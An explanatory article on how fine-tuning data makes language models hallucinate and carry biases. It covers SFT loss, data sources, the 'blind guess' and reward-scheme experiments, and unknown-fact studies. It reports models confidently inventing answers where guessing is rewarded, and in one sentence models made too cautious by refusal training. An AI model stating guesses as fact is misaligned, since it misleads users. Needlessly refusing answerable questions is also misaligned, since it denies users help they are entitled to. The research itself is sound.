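# How fine-tuning on existing data reinforces biases and hallucinations in language models

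## Fine-tuning, its data and the two failures

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers build the model in stages. In the first, pre-training, they run it over an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code. They adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next in each document. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion parameters that was pre-trained on 20 trillion tokens. A model that has only been pre-trained is called a base model.

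A base model continues text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. In *SELF-INSTRUCT*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) gave instructions to GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known base model, and found that it usually wrote irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop. On 119 tasks it scored 6.8 on ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 100 how far an output overlaps with a reference answer. After further training on examples of instructions and answers, the same model scored 39.9. Fine-tuning is further training of this kind, on a much smaller and more deliberately chosen set of texts, and it turns a base model into an assistant.

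### From base model to assistant

The usual first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect pairs of a prompt and a good answer, the instruction data, and train the model to reproduce the answers. Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of the answer. The quantity that training pushes down, the loss, is then

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The loss on an answer is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gives each of its tokens, given the prompt and the answer so far. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token with probability 0.1 adds about 2.3. The sum normally leaves out the prompt's tokens. Wang and colleagues set the weight of those tokens to zero, and *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) likewise computed the loss on assistant responses only, across 200,000 conversations. For multi-turn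 chats, NVIDIA's developers deliberately put some mediocre assistant replies into the earlier turns and trained only on the last reply, so that the model would learn to cope with a poor history without learning to write one.

The formula does not account for whether the training answer is true. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the training answer is mistakenly "Sydney". A model that gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.85 and "Sydney" 0.10 has a loss of 2.3, and training will move probability from "Canberra" to "Sydney" until the loss is small. The formula does not account for fairness either. If every engineer in the training answers is a man, the loss is lowest for a model that also makes every engineer a man. SFT trains the model to reproduce the given answers, including their errors, their biases and any facts the model can only guess.

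How much SFT changes a model is open to dispute. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues trained models on answers alone, with the instructions deleted, so the training could not teach which answer belongs to which request. With another language model as judge, these models still won over 40% of comparisons against models given ordinary SFT on the same data, while the base models won less than 10%. The researchers then took a base model without fine-tuning and multiplied its probabilities by those of a hand-written program with three rules: make the end of the answer steadily more likely, make a handful of words less likely, and penalise words already used. The combination won about 24% of comparisons against an instruction-tuned version of the same model. They also cite earlier work in which roughly 78% of the tokens an instruction-following model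 produced were the ones its base model would have picked.

Much of what an assistant does therefore seems to be in the base model already, and a little fine-tuning brings it out. High agreement between the two models doesn't rule out factual errors, though, because a wrong date can differ from a right one by a single token. A model could agree with its base version on 95 tokens in 100 and get the facts wrong in the other five.

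Most developers follow SFT with training on preference data, which records raters' preferences between two or more answers. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) summarises the procedure OpenAI made standard. Developers first fit a second model, the reward model, to people's rankings of answers. They then use PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, to adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher with the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler method, needs no reward model and directly raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

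Developers can label preference pairs without having a rater compare the answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes pairs in which a model with 32 billion parameters wrote the preferred answer and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected answer. The developers assumed that the larger model's answer was better.

### Where the answers come from

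Since the model learns to reproduce the answers, it matters who wrote them. Some come from people who write them specifically for fine-tuning. The best-known open example is OpenAssistant, which Kilcher and colleagues released in April 2023. It contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages from over 13,500 volunteers, who played both the user and the assistant. Those playing the assistant often looked things up before they replied, which put facts into the data that the model being trained may never have learned. A small number of contributors wrote a large share of the messages, English and Spanish dominate, and the 270 contributors who answered a survey were overwhelmingly male. Kilcher and colleagues advise users of the data to keep the heavy contributors in mind when they consider its biases.

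Older datasets are another source of fine-tuning data. Researchers in language processing had spent years labelling text for narrow tasks such as translation or judging whether a review is favourable. A simple template can turn each labelled example into a prompt and an answer. For example, the prompt can contain a review and the question "Is this review positive or negative?", with the label as the answer. *A Tale of Pronouns* (Attanasio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2022 FLAN collection holds more than 1,800 tasks in this form. The answers tend to be terse, and any skew in the old labels carries over into the new data.

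Models can also write the data. For Self-Instruct, in December 2022, Wang and colleagues wrote 175 tasks by hand, then had GPT-3 continue lists of eight tasks, six of their own and two it had generated earlier. They discarded new instructions that were too similar to existing ones, had GPT-3 supply inputs and answers, and ended with 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples. One of the researchers checked a random 200 and judged the answer correct and acceptable in 58% of them. The inputs were also skewed. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, GPT-3 mostly invented sentences without any, so for such tasks the researchers fixed the label first and then asked for a matching sentence.

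GPT-3 both generated the data here and was fine-tuned on it. For Alpaca, released in 2023, a Stanford group used a similar method but fine-tuned a smaller model from Meta on answers generated by a stronger OpenAI model. The model that generates training data is called the teacher, and the model trained on that data is called the student.

The fourth source is chatbot users. ShareGPT consists of conversations with ChatGPT that people chose to post online, and by April 2023 developers had used such conversations to train an open model, Vicuna. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) counts 181,577 prompts in ShareGPT after cleaning and classes it as human-generated. That is right for the prompts, but ChatGPT wrote the answers, so for SFT this is teacher-written data with realistic questions. WildChat, a later and larger collection, holds about a million real conversations,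 according to *Talking Past the Machine* (2026).

Developers now mix all of these, and the mixtures have grown quickly. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) reports 939,000 records in the SFT data of Tülu 3, a widely used open recipe from late 2024. It reports over 40 million in NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron mixture, which covers all of post-training (everything after pre-training) and which the paper describes as the largest open mixture. The SFT mixture for the ordinary chat version of Olmo 3 has 2,152,112 prompts. About 600,000 are mathematics and programming, and another 310,572 are reasoning problems whose answers a program can check. WildChat supplies 302,406 (14%). FLAN is down to 89,981 and OpenAssistant to 7,132 (0.3%).

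Developers often keep the questions people wrote but replace their answers with a model's. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before it replies, the developers kept 6,800 OpenAssistant prompts and had DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, write new responses. For the chat version, they replaced old GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers with answers from GPT-4.1.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* shows how far model-written answers had replaced human ones by mid-2026. Its SFT data includes 3.7 million mathematics examples without proofs, with answers from DeepSeek models, and 3.5 million competitive programming examples, with answers from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. The chat data starts with prompts from real users, but the Chinese model GLM-5 writes several replies, a reward model picks one, and GLM-5 then plays the user in the following turns. Such mixtures now include almost no answers from volunteers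 who look things up, and a teacher model's false beliefs or biases can pass to the student through millions of examples.

### Two kinds of hallucination

A hallucination is a fluent but false statement. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) defines it similarly, as a generated claim that contradicts real-world facts. The word covers two different failures, and telling them apart requires questioning the model both before and after fine-tuning.

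Suppose a base model always gives Marie Curie's birth year correctly, as 1867, but gives a different year each time it is asked about an obscure botanist. If the fine-tuned model firmly states that the botanist was born in 1872, it has made a guess beyond knowledge, a false answer to a question the base model could not answer either. If it now gives 1872 for Curie, that is a lost fact, a false answer to a question the base model answered correctly. The best available reply about the botanist is a refusal, an answer that says the model does not know or declines to give the facts asked for, but a refusal about Curie would only hide the loss of a fact.

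Whether a base model counts as unable to answer a question depends on how hard testers try to get the answer. Becker and colleagues broke the OpenAssistant answers into single claims, wrote five questions about each, and sampled two replies to each question from the base model. They counted a claim as known if at least two of the five questions got a supporting reply and no more than two got a contradicting one. By that standard, Qwen3-4B, a small base model from Alibaba, knew 79.4% of the claims that call for knowledge. Unknown examples, which are training examples whose answers the base model cannot produce however the testers ask, come from the remaining fifth. The threshold is lenient, since a claim can pass with two questions for it and two against, so more examples would count as unknown under a stricter one.

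### Three kinds of bias, and what can happen to them

A bias is a consistent lean across many answers, so no single answer proves it. Social bias is a lean in how a model treats or portrays groups of people. Attanasio and colleagues measured one such bias in translation. English "the mechanic" has no gender, but Spanish needs *el mecánico* or *la mecánica*, and a pronoun in each test sentence shows which is correct. Among the translations in which they could find the profession, Flan-T5, a model fine-tuned on FLAN, used the right form for 95% of men in stereotypically male jobs and 39% of women in jobs that run against the stereotype. A second fine-tuned model, mT0, did so for 12% of those women. In Spanish, both models leaned towards the masculine even where the pronoun was "she".

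Cognitive bias is a tendency in judgement like those psychologists have found in people. In anchoring, for example, an irrelevant number earlier in the prompt pulls a later estimate towards it. Opinion bias is a tendency to favour one side of a contested question or the views of one part of the public. The Olmo 3 developers evidently expected models to pick up opinion bias from training data, since they filtered their reasoning data to remove responses that excessively reflected Chinese political values.

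The next thing to settle is where a lean comes from, and some arithmetic helps. Suppose 70% of the nurses in the training data are women. If 70% of the nurses in the model's stories are women, the model has reproduced the bias in its data. If 90% are, it has amplified the bias by 20 percentage points:

amplification = share in the output − share in the data = 90 − 70 = 20 points

A negative result means the bias has shrunk. A rise from 70% to 90% looks larger as odds, which go from 7:3 to 9:1, so two researchers can make the same result seem more or less dramatic. The baseline for amplification is the data. Comparing the output with the real share of women among nurses, or with an even split, answers a different question and can give a result with the opposite sign.

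A model can amplify a bias without any change in its probabilities. Suppose a model has learned its data perfectly and gives "she" a probability of 0.7 after "the nurse said that". If the software always picks the most likely token, the next word will be "she" every time, so its share rises from 70% in the data to 100% in the output with no further training.

Now suppose the fine-tuning data has no nurses in it, only recipes and programming questions, and the assistant still writes 90% of its nurses as women. This bias must come from pre-training. It is a latent bias, a tendency that the model acquires in pre-training but that shows in its behaviour only after fine-tuning, perhaps because the base model never produced a coherent story. In the first example, too, the base model may already have had a 90% bias. If so, the 20 points above the fine-tuning data are left over from pre-training,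 and fine-tuning merely failed to remove them, so the cause of the gap can't be inferred from its size.

Base models already hallucinate and carry biases. Becker and colleagues point out that a base model can hold false beliefs, which it will state consistently however often it is questioned. Attanasio and colleagues expected fine-tuned models to be biased "possibly even beyond the extent of their base models", but they compared Flan-T5 and mT0 only with other translation systems, so their scores cannot show what fine-tuning contributed. To find out what fine-tuning adds, removes or changes, researchers must also test the base model, which is awkward when a base model hardly answers questions. Becker and colleagues solved this by putting a few worked questions and answers before each question, so that the base model would continue the pattern.

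## How copying answers teaches a model to guess

Suppose the fine-tuning data includes a question about when an obscure botanist was born, along with the correct year. The person who wrote the answer knew the year or looked it up. The base model never learned it and can't look it up, but supervised fine-tuning (SFT) still trains the model to state it. One such example has little effect, but thousands can teach the model to give a year whenever a question asks for one, even if it doesn't know the right year.

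Refusing to answer gives a model a higher loss than guessing. Suppose the data includes questions about the birth years of many people the model has no information about, and the correct years are spread evenly over half a century. The model can't match years to names, so its loss is lowest when it gives each of the 50 years a probability of 2%. If each year is one token, the loss is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9, per answer. If the model instead puts half of its probability on "I don't know", each year is left with 1%, and the loss rises to about 4.6. None of the training answers is "I don't know", so training removes any probability on those words.

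Assigning each year a 2% probability is a sound prediction of what the writer will write. But the software then picks one year, and the user reads "She was born in 1872," which sounds as if someone had checked it.

### The argument from 2021 to 2023

Leo Gao, an AI researcher, described the problem in 2021 as a fault of behaviour cloning, which means training a model to make an expert's recorded actions as probable as possible. SFT on human-written answers is behaviour cloning applied to text. In Gao's account, the expert acts on information that the model never sees. Write h for that hidden information, for example an encyclopaedia entry that the expert has open, and x for what the expert then writes. Without h, the best the model can learn is

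P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h)

This is an average of what the expert would write for each possible entry, weighted by the probability the model assigns to that entry. Drawing an answer from this average is equivalent to picking one possible entry at random and writing as if it were the real one. The model also copies the expert's confident tone, but lacks the information that justified it.

Gao's argument also applies to behaviour other than stating facts. An expert with plenty of common sense seldom needs to ask the user for clarification, so a model that copies the expert but has less common sense will seldom ask either, and will fill the gaps with guesses. This can happen even when no information is hidden. If the expert is good at mental arithmetic and rarely uses a calculator, a model that is worse at arithmetic will use one just as rarely. Gao worried most that nothing in the output marks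 the guesses. A model that knows more than its expert has the opposite problem. It collects information it doesn't need and then decides as badly as the expert did. Gao expected the fault to persist even in models more capable than people, because imitation doesn't train a model to match its confidence to its own knowledge.

Two years later, John Schulman took up the subject in a talk. Schulman cofounded OpenAI and, as Manke of UC Berkeley reports, led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT. According to The Decoder, he described a language model as containing a kind of knowledge graph, a network of facts from its training data, and fine-tuning as learning a function that operates on this graph. Suppose the fine-tuning data includes a question about the genre of *Star Wars*, with the answer "Sci-Fi". The graph already contains that fact, so the model learns only to give correct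 answers. Suppose the data also includes a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film, with the answer "Solo". This answer is also correct, but if the graph doesn't contain it, the model learns to answer questions even when it lacks the facts.

Schulman also described the opposite case, in which a model learns to withhold information. The Decoder loosely attributes this to training on "incorrect answers", which here means answers of "I don't know". If a writer who has never heard of the film gives that answer, but the title is in the graph, the model learns to hold back something it could have told the user. Writers of instruction data can make either mistake without noticing, because they don't know what is in the graph. Schulman thought that models could judge fairly well whether they knew the answer to a simple question. He wanted the data to include examples of expressing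 doubt, challenging premises and admitting mistakes. Copying these examples would teach a model the phrases, and reinforcement learning would have to teach it when to use them.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated Schulman's argument and limited it to questions a model must answer from memory. He excluded requests to summarise or translate a text, where the prompt supplies the material, and requests for stories, where invention is welcome. If the model's internal knowledge contains the answer, SFT teaches it to use that knowledge. If not, the model may memorise that single answer, which is harmless but of little use. Or it may generalise, as developers want it to. That is harmful in this case, because the only general lesson in such an example is to make up something plausible.

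Goldberg concluded that SFT alone could not produce truthful answers and that developers must use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives a score for each. Invented answers therefore lose points in the long run.

One reader objected in the comments under Goldberg's post, citing the paper on InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, where models after SFT hallucinated less than both base models and models after reinforcement learning. Another replied that SFT beat reinforcement learning only in the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, and only by a small margin. The comparison with base models is stronger evidence against Goldberg's argument, but it doesn't refute it, because fine-tuning may make answers more accurate overall even if the unknown examples in the data make them less accurate. To separate the two effects, researchers have to keep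 the training the same and change only the unknown examples.

A third reader thought Schulman's picture required a fixed store of facts. Adjusting all of a model's parameters changes that store too, so the model might just learn that the film is *Solo*.

### The blind guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, ran the experiment that the dispute called for. They showed the base model a few worked examples followed by a question, and classed the question as unfamiliar if the model did badly on it. Their hypothesis starts from what a model can do with such questions in training. On familiar examples, its existing knowledge helps it to connect each question with its answer. On unfamiliar ones it has little to go on, but it can still lower its total loss with a single distribution of answers that it uses whatever the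 question. Kang and colleagues call this distribution an intelligent "blind guess":

P_unf(y) = argmin_P Σᵢ L(P(y), sᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar examples

Here y is an answer, L is the loss, and sᵢ is the training signal that comes with example i (in SFT, the target answer). The formula gives the distribution P with the lowest total loss. The guess is blind because P does not depend on the question. Kang and colleagues proposed that a model learns this distribution during fine-tuning and falls back on it when a user later asks something unfamiliar.

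In SFT, the blind guess matches the mix of target answers in the unfamiliar examples. If half of them are B and half are C, a model that gives B and C 50% each has a loss of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, per question. Spreading the probability evenly over A, B, C and D raises the loss to about 1.39. A model that is certain of B has zero loss when the target is B, but infinite loss when it is C.

Kang and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a base model from Meta. They built two training sets from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. The first set spread the target answers evenly over the four letters. The second did so only for familiar questions; for unfamiliar ones, the target was B half the time and C the other half. On familiar test questions, both trained models favoured the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, the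 model trained on the first set drifted towards 25% for each letter. The model trained on the second drifted towards half B and half C, even when the correct answer was A or D.

Kang and colleagues balanced the data so that half of the examples were unfamiliar, which put B and C at 37.5% each over the whole second set. A model that had only learned how common each letter was would have drifted towards 37.5%. The drift towards 50% therefore points to the unfamiliar examples in particular.

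For refusals they turned to TriviaQA, a collection of short factual questions. The base model answered each question 12 times, and a question counted as unfamiliar if more than six of the answers were wrong. Kang and colleagues then fine-tuned three models on differently labelled data:

- correct answers to all questions;
- correct answers to familiar questions, and "I don't know" for unfamiliar ones;
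- the same number of "I don't know" labels, but placed at random, with correct answers everywhere else.

When every training example had a correct answer, the model gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When the unfamiliar examples had "I don't know" as their answer, it refused more often instead, but still answered most familiar questions correctly. When random examples had "I don't know" as their answer, familiarity made no difference to its responses.

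Some of the randomly placed refusals must have fallen on questions the model could answer, which is Schulman's converse case. The model learned to say "I don't know" some of the time, regardless of what it knew. So adding refusals at random doesn't help, and the right places for them differ from one model to the next. *KARL* (2026) notes that refusal training in general requires developers to question each model extensively to find out where its labels belong, and that they can't easily reuse those labels for another model. Careful placement doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes that models can be too cautious after refusal training, or still hallucinate.

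These results depend on cut-offs that make "unfamiliar" a much wider category than "unknown". On MMLU, Kang and colleagues classed a question as unfamiliar when the negative log probability of the correct option exceeded 0.36, which is a probability below about 70%. A question could therefore count as unfamiliar even if the base model gave the correct option a clearly higher probability than any other. On TriviaQA, a question could count as unfamiliar even if the base model got it right five times out of 12. The model that learned to refuse unfamiliar questions therefore learned to refuse some that the base model could sometimes answer correctly.

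The experiments also address part of the third reader's objection. Kang and colleagues found the fallback when they fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that reduces computation by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small number of added ones. They did not test what happens when developers adjust every parameter.

### When guessing pays

Goldberg expected reinforcement learning to stop models from guessing. In experiments by Kang and colleagues, it did so only when abstaining scored higher than a wrong answer. They added a fifth option, E, to MMLU for abstaining, and let the model answer "I don't know" on TriviaQA. They then trained with PPO under two reward schemes. Both gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for an incorrect one. The first gave −3 for abstaining, and the second gave 0.

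With four options, a blind guess earns on average

0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75

This is better than abstaining when abstaining scores −3, but worse when it scores 0. More generally, a model with a probability p of being right scores 2p − 3(1 − p), or 5p − 3, on average by answering. Answering is therefore better than abstaining for any p above zero in the first scheme, but only for p above 60% in the second.

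| Chance of being right | Average reward for answering | Better choice if abstaining earns −3 | Better choice if abstaining earns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −2.95 | answer | abstain |
| 25% | −1.75 | answer | abstain |
| 60% | 0 | answer | no difference |
| 90% | +1.5 | answer | answer |

The results matched the arithmetic. On familiar questions, models trained under both schemes favoured the correct answer. As questions became less familiar, models trained under the first scheme guessed more, while those trained under the second abstained more. So reinforcement learning alone doesn't discourage models from making up answers. Many tests and raters recreate the first scheme by treating "I don't know" as an error.

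Developers can move the threshold by changing the penalty. If an incorrect answer loses 8 points instead of 3, answering raises the expected score only when the model has more than an 80% chance of being right. But no setting eliminates all errors. Even if a model estimates its chances perfectly and answers whenever they exceed 60%, it will be wrong almost four times in ten on questions where its chance of being right is just above 60%.

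A year earlier, Goldberg had sketched a reward much like the second scheme, with high scores for correct answers, lower ones for abstaining and strongly negative ones for errors. He also foresaw that a model that never produces "I don't know" can never be rewarded for it. Kang and colleagues therefore started with models that had already learned through SFT to abstain on 50% of MMLU questions and 40% of TriviaQA questions. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) traces the three-way reward to work by Godin and colleagues in 2019, and brings abstention into current SFT and reinforcement learning.

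### When the reward model guesses too

Kang and colleagues could score short answers against a key. For longer texts, developers usually rely on a reward model, which is itself a fine-tuned language model and can lack the knowledge to judge a text. To see what happens then, Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. In every case, half of the familiar examples were correct. When all the unfamiliar examples were correct, the reward model learned to predict 1 for unfamiliar answers, whether or not they were correct. When all the unfamiliar examples were incorrect, its predictions moved towards 0.

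Too high a score does more harm here than too low a score because it rewards the assistant for making things up. Kang and colleagues therefore wanted training data in which unfamiliar claims would mostly have low scores. They used the base model's own output, since most of what Llama 2 7B writes about unfamiliar subjects is wrong. A reward model built on Llama 2 7B and trained on such texts learns to give low scores to claims it can't check. They called this a conservative reward model. For comparison, they trained a standard one on texts by GPT-3.5, which contain true statements that Llama 2 7B can't identify as true. On unfamiliar subjects, only the standard reward model gave scores far above the true ones.

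They then used both reward models to train models that write biographies and summarise the plots of films and books. Each true fact in a text scored +2, each false one −3 and each omitted one 0, so the 60% threshold applied to each fact. In the biographies, 47% of the facts were true after plain SFT, 53% after reinforcement learning with the standard reward model and 64% with the conservative one. For plots, the figures were 45%, 54% and 80%. The models trained with the conservative reward model produced at least as many true facts as those trained with SFT alone, so the improvement did not come just from writing less.

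Kang and colleagues' examples show the change in behaviour. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, the SFT model described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy called Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative reward model described a series of short films featuring puppets, which is vaguer but much closer to the truth. However, they used the same automatic fact-checker, FActScore, to label the reward models' training data and to grade the final texts, so any systematic error in the checker could have favoured the method without being noticed.

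### Larger and newer models

Kang and colleagues repeated the TriviaQA tests on Mistral 7B, a base model, for the version they published in 2025, and saw the same pattern with both SFT and reinforcement learning. Llama 2 and Mistral 7B both date from 2023 and are far smaller than models such as Nemotron 3 Ultra. A larger model knows more, so it should find fewer training examples unfamiliar, but these tests can't show whether it treats those that are still unfamiliar in the same way.

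The answers were also short, because researchers can only compare a model's answers with the blind guess if they can write down the full distribution of answers. They can't do that for a biography. The long-form experiments measured how much of the text was true but did not show whether the false parts resembled the unfamiliar training answers. Each model was also trained for a single task and tested on questions of the same type, whereas an assistant's instruction data mixes thousands of tasks.

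Most real questions are partly familiar, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge. Their paper opens with an illustration in which a model is asked about Edith Wilson. It correctly calls her a former First Lady, but says she was married to Lyndon Johnson and gives the wrong years. A model that knows she was a First Lady will guess that her husband was a president. The blind guess describes the extreme case in which nothing in the question is familiar to the model, and there is no comparable formula for partly familiar questions.

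The formula also doesn't explain why models lose facts. A model that guesses blindly only when a question is unfamiliar should still know Marie Curie's birth year, so researchers have looked for another cause of this loss, such as new facts interfering with stored ones. The formula depends on which answers the unfamiliar examples contain, but it doesn't predict how the damage grows as those examples make up more of the data.

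Later work supports the general claim more strongly than the fallback. Becker and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, both much newer than Llama 2, on answers restricted to what each base model knew. The models hallucinated less on two tests of factual writing and largely kept their general abilities. The best results came from rewriting answers to keep only claims the base model could recall consistently, which also improved refusals. They conclude that training answers beyond a model's knowledge drive hallucination, and their results are good evidence for this cause, which Gao, Schulman and Goldberg proposed. But removing the unknown claims doesn't show whether a model that has learned from them reproduces their distribution.

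*Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026) fine-tuned models that answer questions about video, including Qwen3-VL-8B, on questions where the footage gives clues but doesn't settle the answer. The models learned to refuse or to guess, depending on which the training answers did. The guessing carried over to a different set of questions, which ask what a person in a clip will do next. After training on only 147 example guesses, Qwen3-VL-8B guessed on 73.7% of those questions. It guessed correctly on 24.3% of the full set, up from 0.3% before the training, so about a third of its guesses were right.

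This fits the idea that an uncertain model answers the way it learned to answer uncertain cases. The parallel is loose, however, because these models lacked evidence in the footage, whereas Llama 2 lacked knowledge from pre-training. A guess that is right a third of the time is also hardly blind. A closer check would repeat the test with B and C on a large base model from 2026, using full fine-tuning and a realistic mixture of instruction data.

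## What happens when fine-tuning adds new facts

Fine-tuning on new facts can also make a model less accurate on facts it already has. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google. They sorted training examples by whether the model already had the fact, varied the share of examples with new facts, and tested the model on other facts.

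Gekhman and colleagues drew on EntityQuestions, a dataset of questions, such as "Where is Paris located?", built from entries in the public database Wikidata. They trained on 12 kinds of question, including where a person was born, who they married and what the capital of a place is. The model had to answer from memory, a format known as closed-book.

### Four degrees of knowledge

A base model's answer depends partly on how the tester asks, so Gekhman and colleagues put each question to the model in ten different prompts. Each prompt began with four worked examples of the same kind of question, chosen at random. For every prompt they collected one greedy answer, for which the software always picks the most likely token, and 16 sampled answers, for which it picks at random among the likelier tokens. This gave 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers per question, which they used to define four categories:

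- **Highly known:** all ten greedy answers are correct. Asked "Who founded Science of Mind?", the model always answered Ernest Holmes.
- **Maybe known:** some greedy answers are correct, but not all. Asked "What is the capital of Toledo District?", the model sometimes gave the right answer, Punta Gorda, and sometimes Belmopan.
- **Weakly known:** no greedy answer is correct, but at least one sampled answer is. Asked "What kind of work does Scott McGrew do?", the model gave greedy answers such as "film director" and "actor", but "journalist", which is correct, turned up among the samples.
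- **Unknown:** none of the 170 answers is correct. Asked "Where is Benedict located?", the model suggested Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never Hubbard County.

This is a much stricter test of ignorance than the one Kang and colleagues used, which classed a question as unfamiliar if seven of 12 answers were wrong. The weakly known category is the most doubtful, because one correct answer in 160 is enough to qualify, and a model can easily guess a common job such as "journalist". The unknown category proved reliable. After fine-tuning on other facts, no model in the main comparison answered more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly.

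The scoring accepted only answers that matched the reference exactly. Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 rejected answers and found that 90 were wrong. The other ten were paraphrases of the reference or differed from it only in how specific they were.

About a third of the 81,700 questions available for training were unknown to PaLM 2-S. The share ranged from 5% of questions about which country a place is in to 54% of questions about where a person was educated.

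### Slow to learn, harmful once learned

Every training set contained 6,142 question-answer pairs. Gekhman and colleagues varied the share of unknown examples from none to all and kept the mix of subjects the same. They trained all the model's parameters for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, by which time the model reproduced every training answer. They also recorded the epoch at which the model did best on a separate set of development questions, usually between the fifth and the tenth. Ending training at that epoch is called early stopping.

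The training and test questions had no people, places or other subjects in common, so the new facts couldn't help the model on the test, and if it got a question wrong that it used to answer correctly, it had lost a fact. Gekhman and colleagues did not investigate whether lost facts were gone from the parameters or were still stored there but no longer produced.

The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. At early stopping, it correctly answered most of the known training questions but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. Accuracy on the development questions then fell as it learned the rest.

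Test accuracy fell as the share of unknown examples rose, however long the training lasted. Because the dataset size was fixed, each unknown example replaced a known one, so the drop might have come only from having fewer known examples. To check, Gekhman and colleagues removed the unknown examples and trained again on the smaller datasets. With early stopping, the removal made almost no difference. After 50 epochs, models trained on the full datasets did clearly worse than those trained on the smaller ones, and the gap widened with the share of unknown examples.

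They also trained on sets drawn entirely from one category, and on one set with the natural mixture of categories. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first with early stopping and then after 50 epochs.

| Training examples | All test questions | Highly known test questions | Maybe known test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 |
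| Weakly known | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 |
| Unknown | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 |

Overall accuracy is low throughout because a third of the test questions were also unknown. The column for highly known questions is more informative because the base model had answered all of these correctly with each of the ten prompts. After 50 epochs of fine-tuning on only unknown examples, the model got 44% of the highly known questions wrong. These questions made up less than a quarter of the test but accounted for about 9 points of the 11.7-point drop in overall accuracy.

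Weakly known examples did similar but less severe damage. Training on an answer can therefore be risky even when the model can already sometimes produce it.

### Why half-known facts helped most

Training on maybe known examples gave higher accuracy at early stopping than training on highly known ones (43.6% against 40.5%), although highly known facts might seem the safest training set. Nearly all of the difference came from maybe known test questions, which the base model had answered inconsistently. Accuracy on these questions was 69.9% after training on maybe known examples and 60.1% after training on highly known ones. The two models were almost equally accurate on highly known test questions.

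A plausible reason is that highly known examples only give the model practice at recalling facts it already recalls reliably. With a maybe known example, the model can produce the right answer but sometimes gives a wrong one, such as Punta Gorda instead of Belmopan. Training on such examples rewards the model for producing the stored answer when the prompt doesn't make it easy, and this carries over to other facts that it half knows. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning teaches more than style or format, since the choice of examples affects how well a model uses what it learned in pre-training. With early stopping, the natural mixture did about as well as maybe known examples, so developers may not need to build a dataset entirely from maybe known examples. But with longer training, the mixture lost 1.7 points, while the maybe known set lost almost nothing.

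### The regression

Gekhman and colleagues summed up the relationship in a linear regression, which they fitted to the results of all their mixtures after every epoch:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples fitted ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples fitted ÷ all examples)

An example counts as fitted once the model gives the right answer to it. Consider a dataset that is half known and half unknown. Suppose, purely for illustration, that at early stopping the model has fitted 90% of the known examples and 10% of the unknown ones. These make up 45% and 5% of the whole dataset, so

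accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × 0.45 − 8.3 × 0.05 ≈ 39.8

If training continues until the model has fitted everything, both shares are 50%:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × 0.5 − 8.3 × 0.5 = 36.4

The two coefficients are nearly the same size, so learning one unknown example lowers accuracy slightly more than learning one known example raises it. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy, but its predictions for a particular mixture can be off by several points. In the worked example, accuracy fell by 3.4 points. The model trained on the real half-and-half dataset started higher and fell by 4.2 points, from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% after 50 epochs. The regression describes how accuracy and fitting changed together during training, so the deletion experiment is better evidence that the unknown examples caused the fall.

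Fine-tuning on new facts also lowered accuracy on kinds of question that were absent from the training data. Gekhman and colleagues tested seven of these, such as who founded an organisation or who wrote a book. Accuracy fell by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the kinds of question used in training, and the regression coefficients were smaller, at 3.2 and −3.0. So learning the locations of unfamiliar places can make a model worse at naming founders. Gekhman and colleagues took this as evidence for Schulman's view that the model learns to give answers that its knowledge doesn't support, though interference between new and stored facts could also explain it.

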